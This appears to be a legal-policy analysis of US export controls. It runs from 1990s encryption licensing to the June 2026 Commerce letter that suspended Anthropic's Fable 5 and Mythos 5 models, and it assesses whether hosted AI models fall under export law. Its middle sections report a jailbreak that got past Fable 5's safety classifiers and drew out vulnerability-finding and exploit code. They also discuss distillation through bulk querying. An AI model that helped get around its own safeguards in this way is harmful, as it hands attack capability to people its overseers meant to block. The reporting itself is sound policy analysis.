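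Until 1996 the State Department licensed most strong encryption as a weapon under the Arms Export Control Act, a separate statute that had not lapsed. By then banks and online shops needed the same software, and on 15 November 1996 Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list. The State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (1996) took effect on 30 December and left only encryption products made for military use on the munitions list. Commercial encryption thus moved from a system with a permanent statute to one that depended on an emergency order. The White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), a memorandum also dated 15 November, provided that encryption would return to the munitions list, where the law permitted, if Congress passed a new export law that did not allow adequate controls.

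Clinton set the terms for encryption exports in Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (1996), which he based on IEEPA. Under the 1979 act, the Commerce Department was supposed to lift a national-security control if buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere, unless the President decided to keep it. American software companies had been complaining that buyers could get comparable encryption elsewhere. Clinton ordered that the act's provisions on foreign availability would not apply to encryption. He could do this without asking Congress because those provisions were in effect only through his own earlier order.

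He also directed the government to treat encryption software as a working product rather than as "technology", the export rules' term for technical information. The memorandum applied this to source code, the human-readable form of a program. Daniel Bernstein and Peter Junger, who wanted to publish such code, challenged the controls in court as restrictions on speech. The memorandum also counted posting encryption software on an internet site accessible from abroad as an export, unless the person posting it took adequate precautions against foreign downloads. A programmer in California could therefore need a federal license to post such software on a public server.

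Exporters applied to the Commerce Department for a license. The Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Justice and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency could each review the application, and the NSA's specialists examined the cryptography for the Defense Department. A 1995 order on export licensing gave Commerce nine days to pass an application on and the other agencies 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If an agency missed its deadline, Commerce could treat it as having no objection. Disputes went up through a series of committees. The process was supposed to end within 90 days unless someone appealed to the President, but several events could pause the countdown.

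At first the agencies reviewed encryption exports case by case. The memorandum offered easier licensing for a product after they had reviewed it, and this became the "one-time review". A company submitted a product once, and if the reviewers approved it, the company could sell it to the permitted customers without a new license for each sale.

### The key-recovery condition and its end

In return for faster approval, the government asked companies to build in "key recovery", which lets a trusted third party supply a spare key so that police with a court order can read a suspect's files. During 1997 and 1998, a company could export 56-bit products after a one-time review if it committed to developing key recovery. It had to show progress every six months to keep the privilege.

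Export review began as a check on products and became a way to change their design. No statute required key recovery in software sold at home, but the government was trying to get it by controlling access to foreign markets. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, objected in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that the plan would set up worldwide government surveillance without privacy safeguards.

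The condition lasted about two years. A rule published in the Federal Register (1998) on 31 December 1998 created License Exception ENC, which allowed many encryption exports after a technical review of the product's cryptographic functions. The government also stopped requiring key-recovery plans for 56-bit products. In January 2000, *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), a rule from the Bureau of Export Administration (renamed BIS in 2002), let companies export encryption of any strength to private customers everywhere except in embargoed countries. Companies still had to submit the product for technical review but could begin shipping to these customers 30 days later. Another rule in October eased exports to the European Union and eight other countries.

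Within about three years, the government moved encryption export controls from one department to another, tied exports to a design requirement, dropped that requirement and lifted most of the controls. It made all these changes by regulation, and Congress did not pass a law on any of them.

License Exception ENC still exists. Since 2010, companies have been able to classify most ordinary encryption products themselves and ship them immediately, often with only a yearly report afterwards. The 30-day wait still applies to more sensitive products, such as high-end network equipment and software that uses non-standard cryptography. For these, the company sends BIS and the NSA a classification request that describes the algorithms, key lengths and key management. It can export after 30 days unless BIS has paused the waiting period or told it otherwise, though some sales to foreign governments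 still need a license.

### How far the encryption precedent carries over to AI

This is the closest American precedent for pre-release review of software. For years, companies had to show commercial programs to the government, including its intelligence specialists, before selling them to foreign customers, and they routinely did so. The 30-day limit shows that such a review can have a deadline. It also made the government responsible for acting in time, since a company that heard nothing could ship.

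But encryption reviewers could learn most of what they needed from a description, because the algorithm and key length largely determine how hard a product is to break. Someone has to run a frontier model to learn whether it can find unknown flaws in an operating system, which can't be worked out from its design documents. Because the encryption process mainly required a report, backed by a hold on exports, it is a weaker precedent for making a developer hand over the model itself.

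The larger difference is that the hold applied only to exports. An American company could sell the strongest encryption it could write to any American as soon as it was finished, provided it kept the product off the open internet. This limit came from the law as well as from policy. When Congress wrote IEEPA, it left out the power to regulate "purely domestic transactions" that presidents had under the Trading with the Enemy Act. An emergency order that only kept export rules in force could not support a rule against releasing a model to customers in the United States.

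In practice, an export rule can also shape the domestic product, because a company that does not want to maintain two versions of its software has to build one that it may sell everywhere. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, argued that international communications stayed vulnerable because the dominant American manufacturers had to make products that met the export rules. That claim concerns communications across borders more than software that Americans used among themselves. Some companies did maintain two versions. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit keys in the United States and a 40-bit version elsewhere.

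AI developers may find it harder to separate domestic release from export. A developer that posts a model's weights publicly cannot keep them inside the country, so a rule that counted posting as an export, as the 1996 rule did for encryption, would in effect put a hold on public release. A provider that hosts a model for customers in many countries can block foreign addresses, but if the rule also covers foreign nationals living in the United States, the provider has to know who each user is. If it cannot find out, it may have to choose between breaking the rule and closing the service to everyone.

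The encryption controls also had more historical support than AI review would. When Clinton signed his order in 1996, Congress had been authorizing export controls for 47 years and had seen presidents keep them in force through repeated lapses in the statute. Encryption was already subject to export licensing under a permanent statute, so Clinton was changing the terms of an existing control. In 2000 Congress revived the 1979 act for nine months, and in 2007 it raised the penalties under IEEPA, the law that then kept the export controls in force. A President who declared an emergency to create AI review would have no lapsed statute to continue and no record of Congress accepting compulsory review of AI models before their domestic release.

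## What did the Commerce Department order in June 2026?

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic by letter that it needed a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Unlike Executive Order 14409, which President Trump had signed ten days earlier, the letter threatened penalties. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, and the department withdrew the requirement 18 days later.

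### How an is-informed letter works

Most of BIS's export controls apply to any company that exports a listed product. An is-informed letter adds a legal requirement for one company to get a license before making the specified export. A competitor that sells a similar product but has received no letter can keep exporting as before.

BIS can do this without public rulemaking because its regulations, the EAR, already contain the general rule. Several sections have clauses that let BIS "inform" an exporter that it needs a license because of a particular danger. For example, one clause covers certain cameras and related parts that might end up in foreign military equipment (Code of Federal Regulations, 2022). BIS applies such a clause to a single exporter by sending it a letter. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this lets BIS impose a requirement immediately,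 without the delay of publishing a draft and taking comments.

The government does not publish the letters, so outsiders often learn of one only when the recipient discloses it. Nvidia disclosed one in 2022 because listed companies must tell investors about serious threats to their sales. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to 'transition' operations out of China* (2022) quotes the company's filing, which said that on 26 August the government had informed Nvidia that it needed a license, effective immediately, to export its A100 and forthcoming H100 data-center AI chips to China, Hong Kong or Russia. The requirement also covered any future Nvidia chip that equaled the A100 in both peak performance and the speed of its connections to other chips, according to ITPro's *US imposes sanctions on Nvidia's chip sales in China* (2022). The government said it was acting on the risk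 that China's military would use the chips. Fortune (2022) reported that Nvidia warned it could lose up to $400 million in sales, and that its competitor AMD disclosed new restrictions at the same time.

The law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) wrote that BIS rarely used such letters. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says that by 2026 the Commerce Department was sending them fairly regularly over semiconductors and chip-making equipment bound for China, often before announcing wider public restrictions. But these letters concerned particular buyers or countries, so Nvidia could still sell the A100 in the United States and most of the world after August 2022.

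### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on Tuesday, 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public, and classifiers (smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation) blocked requests that looked like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners who would use it to defend their own systems.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company worked with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers before the launch, and that together they spent thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, but that claim comes from one unnamed source on the company's side. If the claim is right, Fable 5 had passed a voluntary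 pre-release review only days before the government restricted it.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arrived at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, 12 June. According to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), Anthropic would need an individual license before it exported either model "to any destination worldwide or to any ‘foreign person’ wherever located". The requirement also covered deemed exports, in which a foreign person receives controlled technology inside the United States, so it applied to Anthropic's own staff. Export rules do not count permanent residents as foreign persons, so a German engineer could keep working with the models on a green card but not on a temporary work visa.

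The order did not bar Americans from using either model, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and almost no time to build one. The company says the order took effect immediately, while *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic disabled both models for all customers and left its older models running. Anthropic says Fable 5 had been available to hundreds of millions of people.

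Lutnick warned in his letter that failure to comply would bring "prompt criminal and civil penalties", quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal authorities he cited.

One is a provision of ECRA, the 2018 export-control statute, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1). Section 4817 first requires the President to run an interagency process, with public notice and comment, to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Paragraph (b)(1) then directs the Secretary of Commerce to control those technologies. The Secretary may use interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used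 this power before.

The other authority is a regulation, 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b). BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* allows BIS to inform a person that specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR" need a license because of an "unacceptable risk" that foreign military intelligence will benefit. The regulation covers China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and the countries in two of the EAR's most restricted groups. The risk must be that the item will go to an intelligence or reconnaissance organization of one of those countries' armed forces, such as Russia's GRU, or that someone will use it to develop, produce, operate or maintain military equipment in support of such an organization.

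Lawyers dispute whether either provision covers a model that customers use over the internet. Applying for a license would not have resolved the matter quickly. BIS reviews applications under section 744.22 with a presumption of denial. Under ECRA, applications for emerging technologies also go through the 1995 licensing procedure that once applied to encryption, and that procedure can take 90 days or more.

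### Two accounts of the jailbreak

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic that also supplies much of its computing power, found one for Fable 5, and the government learned of it. The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was and how Anthropic responded.

David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, gave the fullest version of the administration's case in a post on 13 June. He described it as what he believed to be true after talking to people inside and outside government. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) summarizes the post. Sacks wrote that a partner trusted by both sides had bypassed the guardrails separating Fable 5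 from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Amodei to fix the flaw or take the model down, and Amodei refused. According to Sacks, the administration then "reluctantly" imposed the export control and wanted to lift it as soon as Anthropic had fixed the flaw.

In his letter, Lutnick instead cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, which is the risk required to invoke section 744.22. Bloomberg reports that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. According to Tom's Hardware, the news site Semafor reported that the White House suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak, and that it blocks its products inside China.

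In its statement on the night of the letter, Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It described the jailbreak as little more than asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company called the order a misunderstanding. It did not mention being asked to fix or withdraw the model.

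Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. In one case, the Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tested could do the same, even its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are sound, the jailbreak gave a foreign intelligence service nothing it could not already get elsewhere.

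That only partly addresses the administration's worry. Fable 5 had stronger abilities behind its safeguards than the other models did, so officials could reasonably fear what a second or third attempt would extract, even if the first produced only routine work. Anthropic says the jailbreak was narrow. By its account, the jailbreak unlocked one borderline kind of request that the classifiers blocked as a precaution, and no tester had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of dangerous behavior. Most of the public technical evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in the outcome, but the administration has not published an evaluation that contradicts it.

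Some observers suspected another motive. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had blacklisted the company on national-security grounds. Sacks denied any connection. But Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export control as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. This selectivity is hard to explain if officials were worried about the flaws themselves. It would make more sense if they thought that only the Mythos-class models were dangerous once someone got past the safeguards.

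### How the restrictions ended

Anthropic negotiated, and its technical staff met officials almost daily. On 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. An Anthropic customer also sued. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions and requested answers by 26 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo published the questions as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026). The members asked whether the department had tested other developers' models against the same standard, and whether it had asked Anthropic to fix the problem before issuing the order.

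On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that it cleared Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. Lutnick listed them in an annex and exempted their foreign employees as well as Anthropic's. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). (OpenAI released GPT-5.6 the same day, to a short list of partners that the government had approved.)

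The second letter left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. For the next four days, Anthropic's foreign engineers could work with the version that had fewer safeguards but still needed a license for the version built for the public.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 went back online the next day. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also stops harmless coding requests more often. This somewhat supports Sacks's claim that the company could fix the problem, although the fix took about two weeks and the letter had allowed hours at most.

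Lutnick based the withdrawal partly on commitments from Anthropic. Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that the company agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department reserved the right to restore the license requirement if Anthropic did not keep these commitments or if circumstances changed.

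### Who had to approve the letter?

In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told a House Foreign Affairs Committee budget hearing that no interagency review had taken place in the case and that none was required (S&P Global, 2026). The Departments of State, Defense and Energy review license applications but do not have to sign off on an is-informed letter, so the Commerce Department could restrict the models on its own.

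Representative Pramila Jayapal asked about a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the jailbreak with the White House before Lutnick acted. Kessler would not confirm or deny it. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said another part of the department was responsible for that assessment and pointed to CAISI. Anthropic says that CAISI researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The company's account makes it harder to tell which evaluation Kessler meant, although strong safeguards can still have a flaw.

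The June letter recalled a model that customers had been using for three days, and Lutnick did not demand test results or a copy of the model. But in the talks that followed, Anthropic promised designated government partners expanded early access to unreleased models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered the government's testers computing power for their research and staff to work alongside them.

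At the hearing, Representative Ami Bera doubted that the government could compel the next developer to come forward under a voluntary order. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the order's path. The text of section 744.22(b) does not distinguish between products already on the market and those not yet released, so if the clause covers these models at all, BIS could send the next letter before a launch.

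## Does export-control law reach a hosted AI model?

Kessler's warning has legal force only if export-control law covers a model that customers use over the internet. The government would have to show that the model is an item the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) cover, that letting someone use it counts as exporting it, and that some provision requires a license for that export.

Lawyers who analyzed the June letter differ on how much of this the government can show. Rozenshtein finds a "facially plausible" legal framework that fits the model weights best, might cover some of the model's answers, and may not cover ordinary use at all. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat a chat with a model as a disclosure of the model's technology. Mayer Brown describes two of the government's claims as novel: that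 the EAR cover an AI model, and that giving someone access to it is an export.

### Is a model technology or software?

The EAR cover physical goods, software and technology. Under ECRA, the 2018 export-control statute, technology includes information needed to develop, produce or use another item, whether or not the information has a physical form. A blueprint for a turbine blade qualifies because a factory needs it to make the blade.

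Model weights fit the definition of "technology" fairly well, because they are information and nobody can run the model without them. In January 2025 BIS added the weights of some advanced models to its control list as entry 4E091, where the "E" stands for technology.

Lutnick went further and put the license requirement on the two models themselves. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never treated an AI model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The EAR's definition of technology does include the word "models", but the firm points out that the word has been there since at least 1996. It presumably refers to things like engineering models.

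The definition also requires that the technology help people make or use some other item, and Lutnick did not name one. Mayer Brown says that the EAR use "required" where the statute uses "necessary", while Rozenshtein quotes the EAR as using "necessary" too. Under either word, a general-purpose model is hard to call necessary for any particular hacking tool, since skilled people build such tools without one. The government would have a stronger argument that the weights are necessary for using the model, which is itself software.

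A developer might reply that the weights are also software. The deemed-export rule covers sharing technology and source code (the instructions a programmer writes) with foreign nationals inside the United States, but it excludes object code (the version a computer executes). Weights resemble object code in that people can run them but not read them. If a court accepted the comparison, a German engineer in San Francisco could handle the weights without a license, although sending them to Berlin would still be an export.

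Section 744.22(b), one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, applies to any item subject to the EAR, so neither model had to be on BIS's control list. Items of American origin are generally subject to the EAR, which gives the government a reasonable case that it can control at least the weights. It has a weaker case that users receive the weights or anything else the EAR control.

### Does answering a prompt export anything?

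Suppose someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 to check a spreadsheet formula. The question goes to a server in the United States, where the model generates an answer. The text of the answer goes back to Toronto, but the model's weights stay on the server.

Lutnick's letter restricted "sending or taking" the models out of the country and their "release" to foreign persons anywhere. On the government's reading, an American who opened the app on holiday in Paris would be receiving an export because of her location, and so would a French student in Boston because of his citizenship.

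When the American in Paris uses a hosted model, there is an export only if something leaves the United States. BIS had long held that remote use of a computer does not meet that test. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS did not treat remote access to cloud software as an export if the user received no technology or source code. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes BIS's older guidance that "the service of providing computational capacity would not be subject to the EAR". BIS reasoned that the provider does not ship or transmit any commodity, software or technology to the customer.

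Advisory opinions are guidance, so BIS can change its position. But cloud companies had relied on these three for years, and all were still on BIS's website at the end of June 2026. The government was thus penalizing Anthropic's access under threat of prosecution while still advising the rest of the industry that remote access was not an export.

To reach the French student in Boston, the government needs the deemed-export rule. Section 734.13(b) treats a "release in the United States of 'technology' or source code to a foreign person" as an export to that person's home country. A release under the EAR therefore means a disclosure, not a product launch. In a 2016 rule quoted by Harvard Law Review, BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" is not one either because it does not reveal the technology. The student sees the model's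 answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

The letter's legal basis was strongest for Anthropic's own foreign engineers. Some of them work directly with the weights, and the Harvard essay accepts that such access is probably a release under the EAR. But Rozenshtein warned that barring these employees could keep out some of the people needed to fix the flaw that worried the government.

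### The answers themselves, and distillation

A hosted model may give a user abroad knowledge they did not have before, and the text containing it crosses the border. This helps the government distinguish using a model from renting computing power, where customers get back the results of their own programs.

Rozenshtein suggests that some of a model's answers might themselves be technology. If a user in another country asks for working code to break into a particular router, the reply may contain information necessary for developing or using controlled hacking software. An answer about a spreadsheet formula contains no such information. This theory avoids the question of whether access discloses the model, because the user plainly receives the answer.

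But this argument supports controlling only dangerous answers, and Lutnick restricted all use. Rozenshtein says Commerce would have to justify the wider ban as a precaution, because Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably block the dangerous answers. Anthropic and the administration disagreed about whether they could. The Harvard essay adds that Lutnick's letter did not mention individual answers or say which controlled items they would help someone build. Answers that nobody has requested yet also look like "potential access", which BIS had said is not a release.

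The government could instead argue that access to a hosted model gives away the technology through distillation, in which users send a model a massive number of questions and train their own model on the answers. As evidence, it could cite Anthropic's own frequent warnings that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract its models' abilities this way.

The Harvard essay answers by comparing distillation to reverse-engineering object code. The EAR do not treat giving object code to a foreign person in the United States as a deemed export, even though engineers can, through difficult and inefficient work, reconstruct something like the original source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chat should not count as a disclosure of weights just because distillation is possible.

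That comparison works well for the student in Boston but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export of software. Distillation also takes far more queries than an ordinary customer makes. The risk of distillation is a good reason to cut off accounts that send suspicious bulk requests, but it is much weaker support for the claim that one question from Toronto exports the model.

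### Does the exclusion for published material help?

Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the EAR. The Harvard essay calls this exclusion a "plausible out" for Anthropic because it covers software that has spread widely, and the public was already using Fable 5.

The public could use Fable 5 but could not obtain a copy, so Anthropic could claim to have published the model only by arguing that letting people use a model gives them the model. Commerce needs to prove the same point to show an export. The exclusion therefore works best as a fallback. Anthropic could argue first that use discloses nothing, so there is no export, and then that if use does disclose the model, Anthropic had already disclosed it to the world.

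Even the fallback would not cover Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. It would not help the developer of an unreleased hosted model either, because nobody outside the company has received anything yet.

### Section 4817 and the missing identification

The other provision Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Subsection (a) requires the President to identify those technologies first, with public comment, and it is not obvious that the Secretary can act before that process ends.

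The government would argue that an interim control is meant for urgent cases. A model can go from announcement to worldwide use in a day, so the power would be useless against it if months of public comment had to come first. Congress also specifically mentioned informing a single person that a license is required, which is what Lutnick did.

A developer would answer that "interim" refers to the time between identifying a technology and writing a permanent regulation. This reading better fits the order of the section. If the Secretary could impose interim controls on anything he considered an emerging technology, he would never need the process Congress required. Neither Mayer Brown nor the Harvard essay cites an earlier finding that frontier models are an emerging technology, so on this reading Lutnick acted too soon.

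Even if the government won this argument, it would still have to show that using a hosted model counts as exporting it, because Section 4817 lets the Secretary control exports of an identified technology.

### Can a rule about military intelligence cover the whole world?

Section 744.22(b) lets BIS require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will help military intelligence in one of the listed countries, and it requires no identification process. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for finding such a risk. But the firm calls it unprecedented to require a license for every foreign person because of that risk, regardless of country or use.

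The government's best argument for restricting more than the listed countries is that intelligence officers can hide their identities. A Chinese officer can open an account through a company in Singapore, and a ban limited to China will not stop him if Anthropic cannot tell him from a real Singaporean customer. This is a fair argument, and it might justify requiring a license wherever the provider cannot verify the customer's identity.

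The letter went well past that. It applied equally to an anonymous account and to a Canadian engineer whom Anthropic had employed and vetted for years. If the mere possibility of an intermediary allows a worldwide ban, the list of countries in section 744.22 limits almost nothing, because an intermediary is possible for nearly any product. Lutnick's second letter, two weeks later, also weakens the government's position. It exempted the foreign employees of more than 100 institutions from the requirement for Mythos 5, so a narrower rule was evidently possible.

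Mayer Brown suggests a more conventional approach, in which BIS could identify the technical features that make a model dangerous and publish a control on models with those features in entry 0Y521, a holding category on the control list. Developers would then know in advance which models need a license, and the same rule would apply to every developer. The government would still have to show that using a listed model is an export.

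### The bill that would have supplied the power

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*. The bill would amend ECRA to let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. WilmerHale reported in November that the bill had still not become law.

Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both read the bill as a sign that existing law does not cover remote access, since the House would have had little reason to grant BIS a power it already had. Taken alone, the bill is modest evidence, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to remove doubt, and the opinion of one chamber in 2026 does not settle what Congress meant in 2018. BIS's own conduct is stronger evidence. WilmerHale notes that the agency had advocated for the bill, apparently on the premise that it needed a change in the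 statute. A court would probably ask why BIS had sought a power from Congress that it later claimed it already had.

### The control on model weights that nobody enforced

The EAR once contained a specific control on frontier models, and commentary on the June letter is slightly wrong about that control's history. In the last week of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, created entry 4E091 to control the weights of certain advanced closed-weight models.

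Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* describes the scope of the export-control entry for model weights. The entry covered models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> or more computing operations, and exporting their weights to any country would have required a license. It excluded weights that the developer had published, as well as closed models less powerful than the best published ones. BIS believed that no existing model met the threshold. The rule also extended American jurisdiction to weights produced abroad with certain chips subject to American export controls.

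Companies were supposed to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 May 2025, but days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* explains that BIS announced only a plan to rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it in the meantime. Wiley Rein's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Guidance* (2025) likewise reported that a Federal Register notice was still to come.

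The notice took another 18 months. In the meantime, the rule's text caused confusion because it had moved an older license requirement for advanced chips from one section of the EAR to another. According to Holland & Knight (2026), companies asked BIS whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that it did (Crowell & Moring, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked for updates on 26 August 2026, still contained parts of the Diffusion Rule.

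When Lutnick wrote to Anthropic in June, BIS was not enforcing entry 4E091 but had not removed it. Mayer Brown correctly describes this as a policy of non-enforcement. Rozenshtein wrongly says that Trump rescinded the rule immediately on retaking office, and the Harvard essay wrongly says that BIS rescinded it in May 2025. Although the entry remained in place, it does not support the June letter, because Lutnick did not cite it and it controlled weights, which Anthropic's customers never received.

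BIS removed the entry on 19 November 2026, ending the only standing license requirement written for model weights. The EAR can still apply to weights, because BIS can require a license by letter for an unlisted item if the conditions of section 744.22(b) or a similar clause are met.

### What the November 2026 rule controls

The rule that removed 4E091, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), is mainly about chips. It responds to Chinese companies that earlier controls had kept from buying the best American chips and that rented time on them in other countries instead. The rule took effect on publication, with public comments to follow. BIS's announcement said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it.

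The new section 744.24 requires a license to export advanced chips if the exporter knows they are going to a data center that will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to certain customers. These are companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", added up across all the chips those customers can access. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) calculates that 758 of Nvidia's H100 chips are enough to exceed it.

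Unlike the June letter, this control starts with the shipment of a physical object. BIS has long restricted goods based on how the buyer will use them, and here the restricted use is renting out computing power. The rule also covers changes of use after delivery. If a data center in Norway buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and a year later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change as an in-country transfer even though the chips haven't moved, and the operator needs a license.

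WilmerHale doubts that BIS has statutory authority for the whole rule, because the rule appears to regulate a service as well as the chips. BIS maintains that an October 2023 control already covered some rented computing power, but that same month it wrote that it was "concerned" about China's use of rented computing and was still considering a regulatory response. Mondaq's *Throwing Away The Toaster* reads that statement as acknowledging that the rules did not then cover the practice.

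The rule gives the government little help with hosted models. Section 744.24 applies to chips in foreign data centers, and National Law Review notes that it does not reach computing power rented from a U.S. facility. A Chinese company that sends prompts to a model in Virginia is using chips that nobody exported. The rule does show that BIS now reads ECRA more broadly than when it wrote its cloud opinions. It also contains a new clause for is-informed letters, though WilmerHale describes that clause as covering exports of specified items. BIS could have used the rule to declare that access to a model is an export, but did not.

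### Could a license condition demand testing before release?

If a developer needs a license, BIS can set conditions for granting it, which could include a test of the model. BIS already does this with hardware. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an outside laboratory to test certain advanced chips before the seller can ship them to China. The Federal Register text also requires the buyer to screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote use of the chips.

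A similar condition for a model might require the developer to let CAISI test it for 30 days before any foreign customer could use it. The application would give the government a report, the condition would give it access, and the wait for a decision would act as a hold. All of this depends on the developer needing a license in the first place, which varies with the kind of launch:

| Launch | Report and access | Hold |
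|---|---|---|
| Hosted, for Americans in the United States only | Only through a license for foreign staff who handle the weights | None on the launch itself |
| Hosted worldwide from American servers | Only if use of the model is an export | On foreign use, if it is an export |
| Hosted worldwide, with copies of the weights on foreign servers | Through a license to send the weights abroad | On sending the weights |
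| Open-weight | Doubtful, because of the exclusion for published material | Doubtful, for the same reason |

In the US-only case, the developer checks that every user is in the country and is a citizen or permanent resident. Serving them exports nothing, so the developer needs no license to which BIS could attach a condition. The developer is still exposed if it employs foreign engineers. During development, BIS could send a letter requiring a license before those engineers work with the weights, and then grant the license only if CAISI may test the model. This would in effect compel access to an unreleased model, and it relies on the strongest part of the government's case. The developer could still refuse, take those engineers off the project and release the model to its US users on schedule. For a company that relies heavily on foreign researchers, that might be more disruptive than a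 month of testing.

BIS has a stronger legal basis for holding up a worldwide launch than a domestic one. If the developer serves foreign customers from the United States, BIS's authority depends on whether use counts as an export, which is disputed. If the developer copies the weights to data centers in Ireland or Japan to give customers faster answers, it sends technology abroad in the ordinary sense, and BIS can call that an export without a new legal theory. BIS would still need a provision that requires a license. Since the removal of 4E091, that would mean a letter with a proper basis or a new entry on the control list. A developer could avoid such a requirement by keeping every copy of the weights in the United States. In either case, it could release the model to Americans while BIS considered the license application, so the hold would delay only the foreign launch.

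Releasing open weights gives everyone in the world a complete copy of the model, but published material is outside the EAR, and even the Diffusion Rule did not control published weights. BIS could send the developer a letter before the release, on the ground that the weights are still unpublished technology about to reach every country at once. The developer would reply that posting them is publication, which does not require a license under the EAR. In 1996 the government addressed this problem for encryption software by defining posting as an export. It has no such rule for model weights and would have to write one, then defend it against free-speech objections. Any test would also have to come before the weights are posted, because denying a license could not hold back weights that are already public.

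## Where does the FDA's power to hold back a drug come from?

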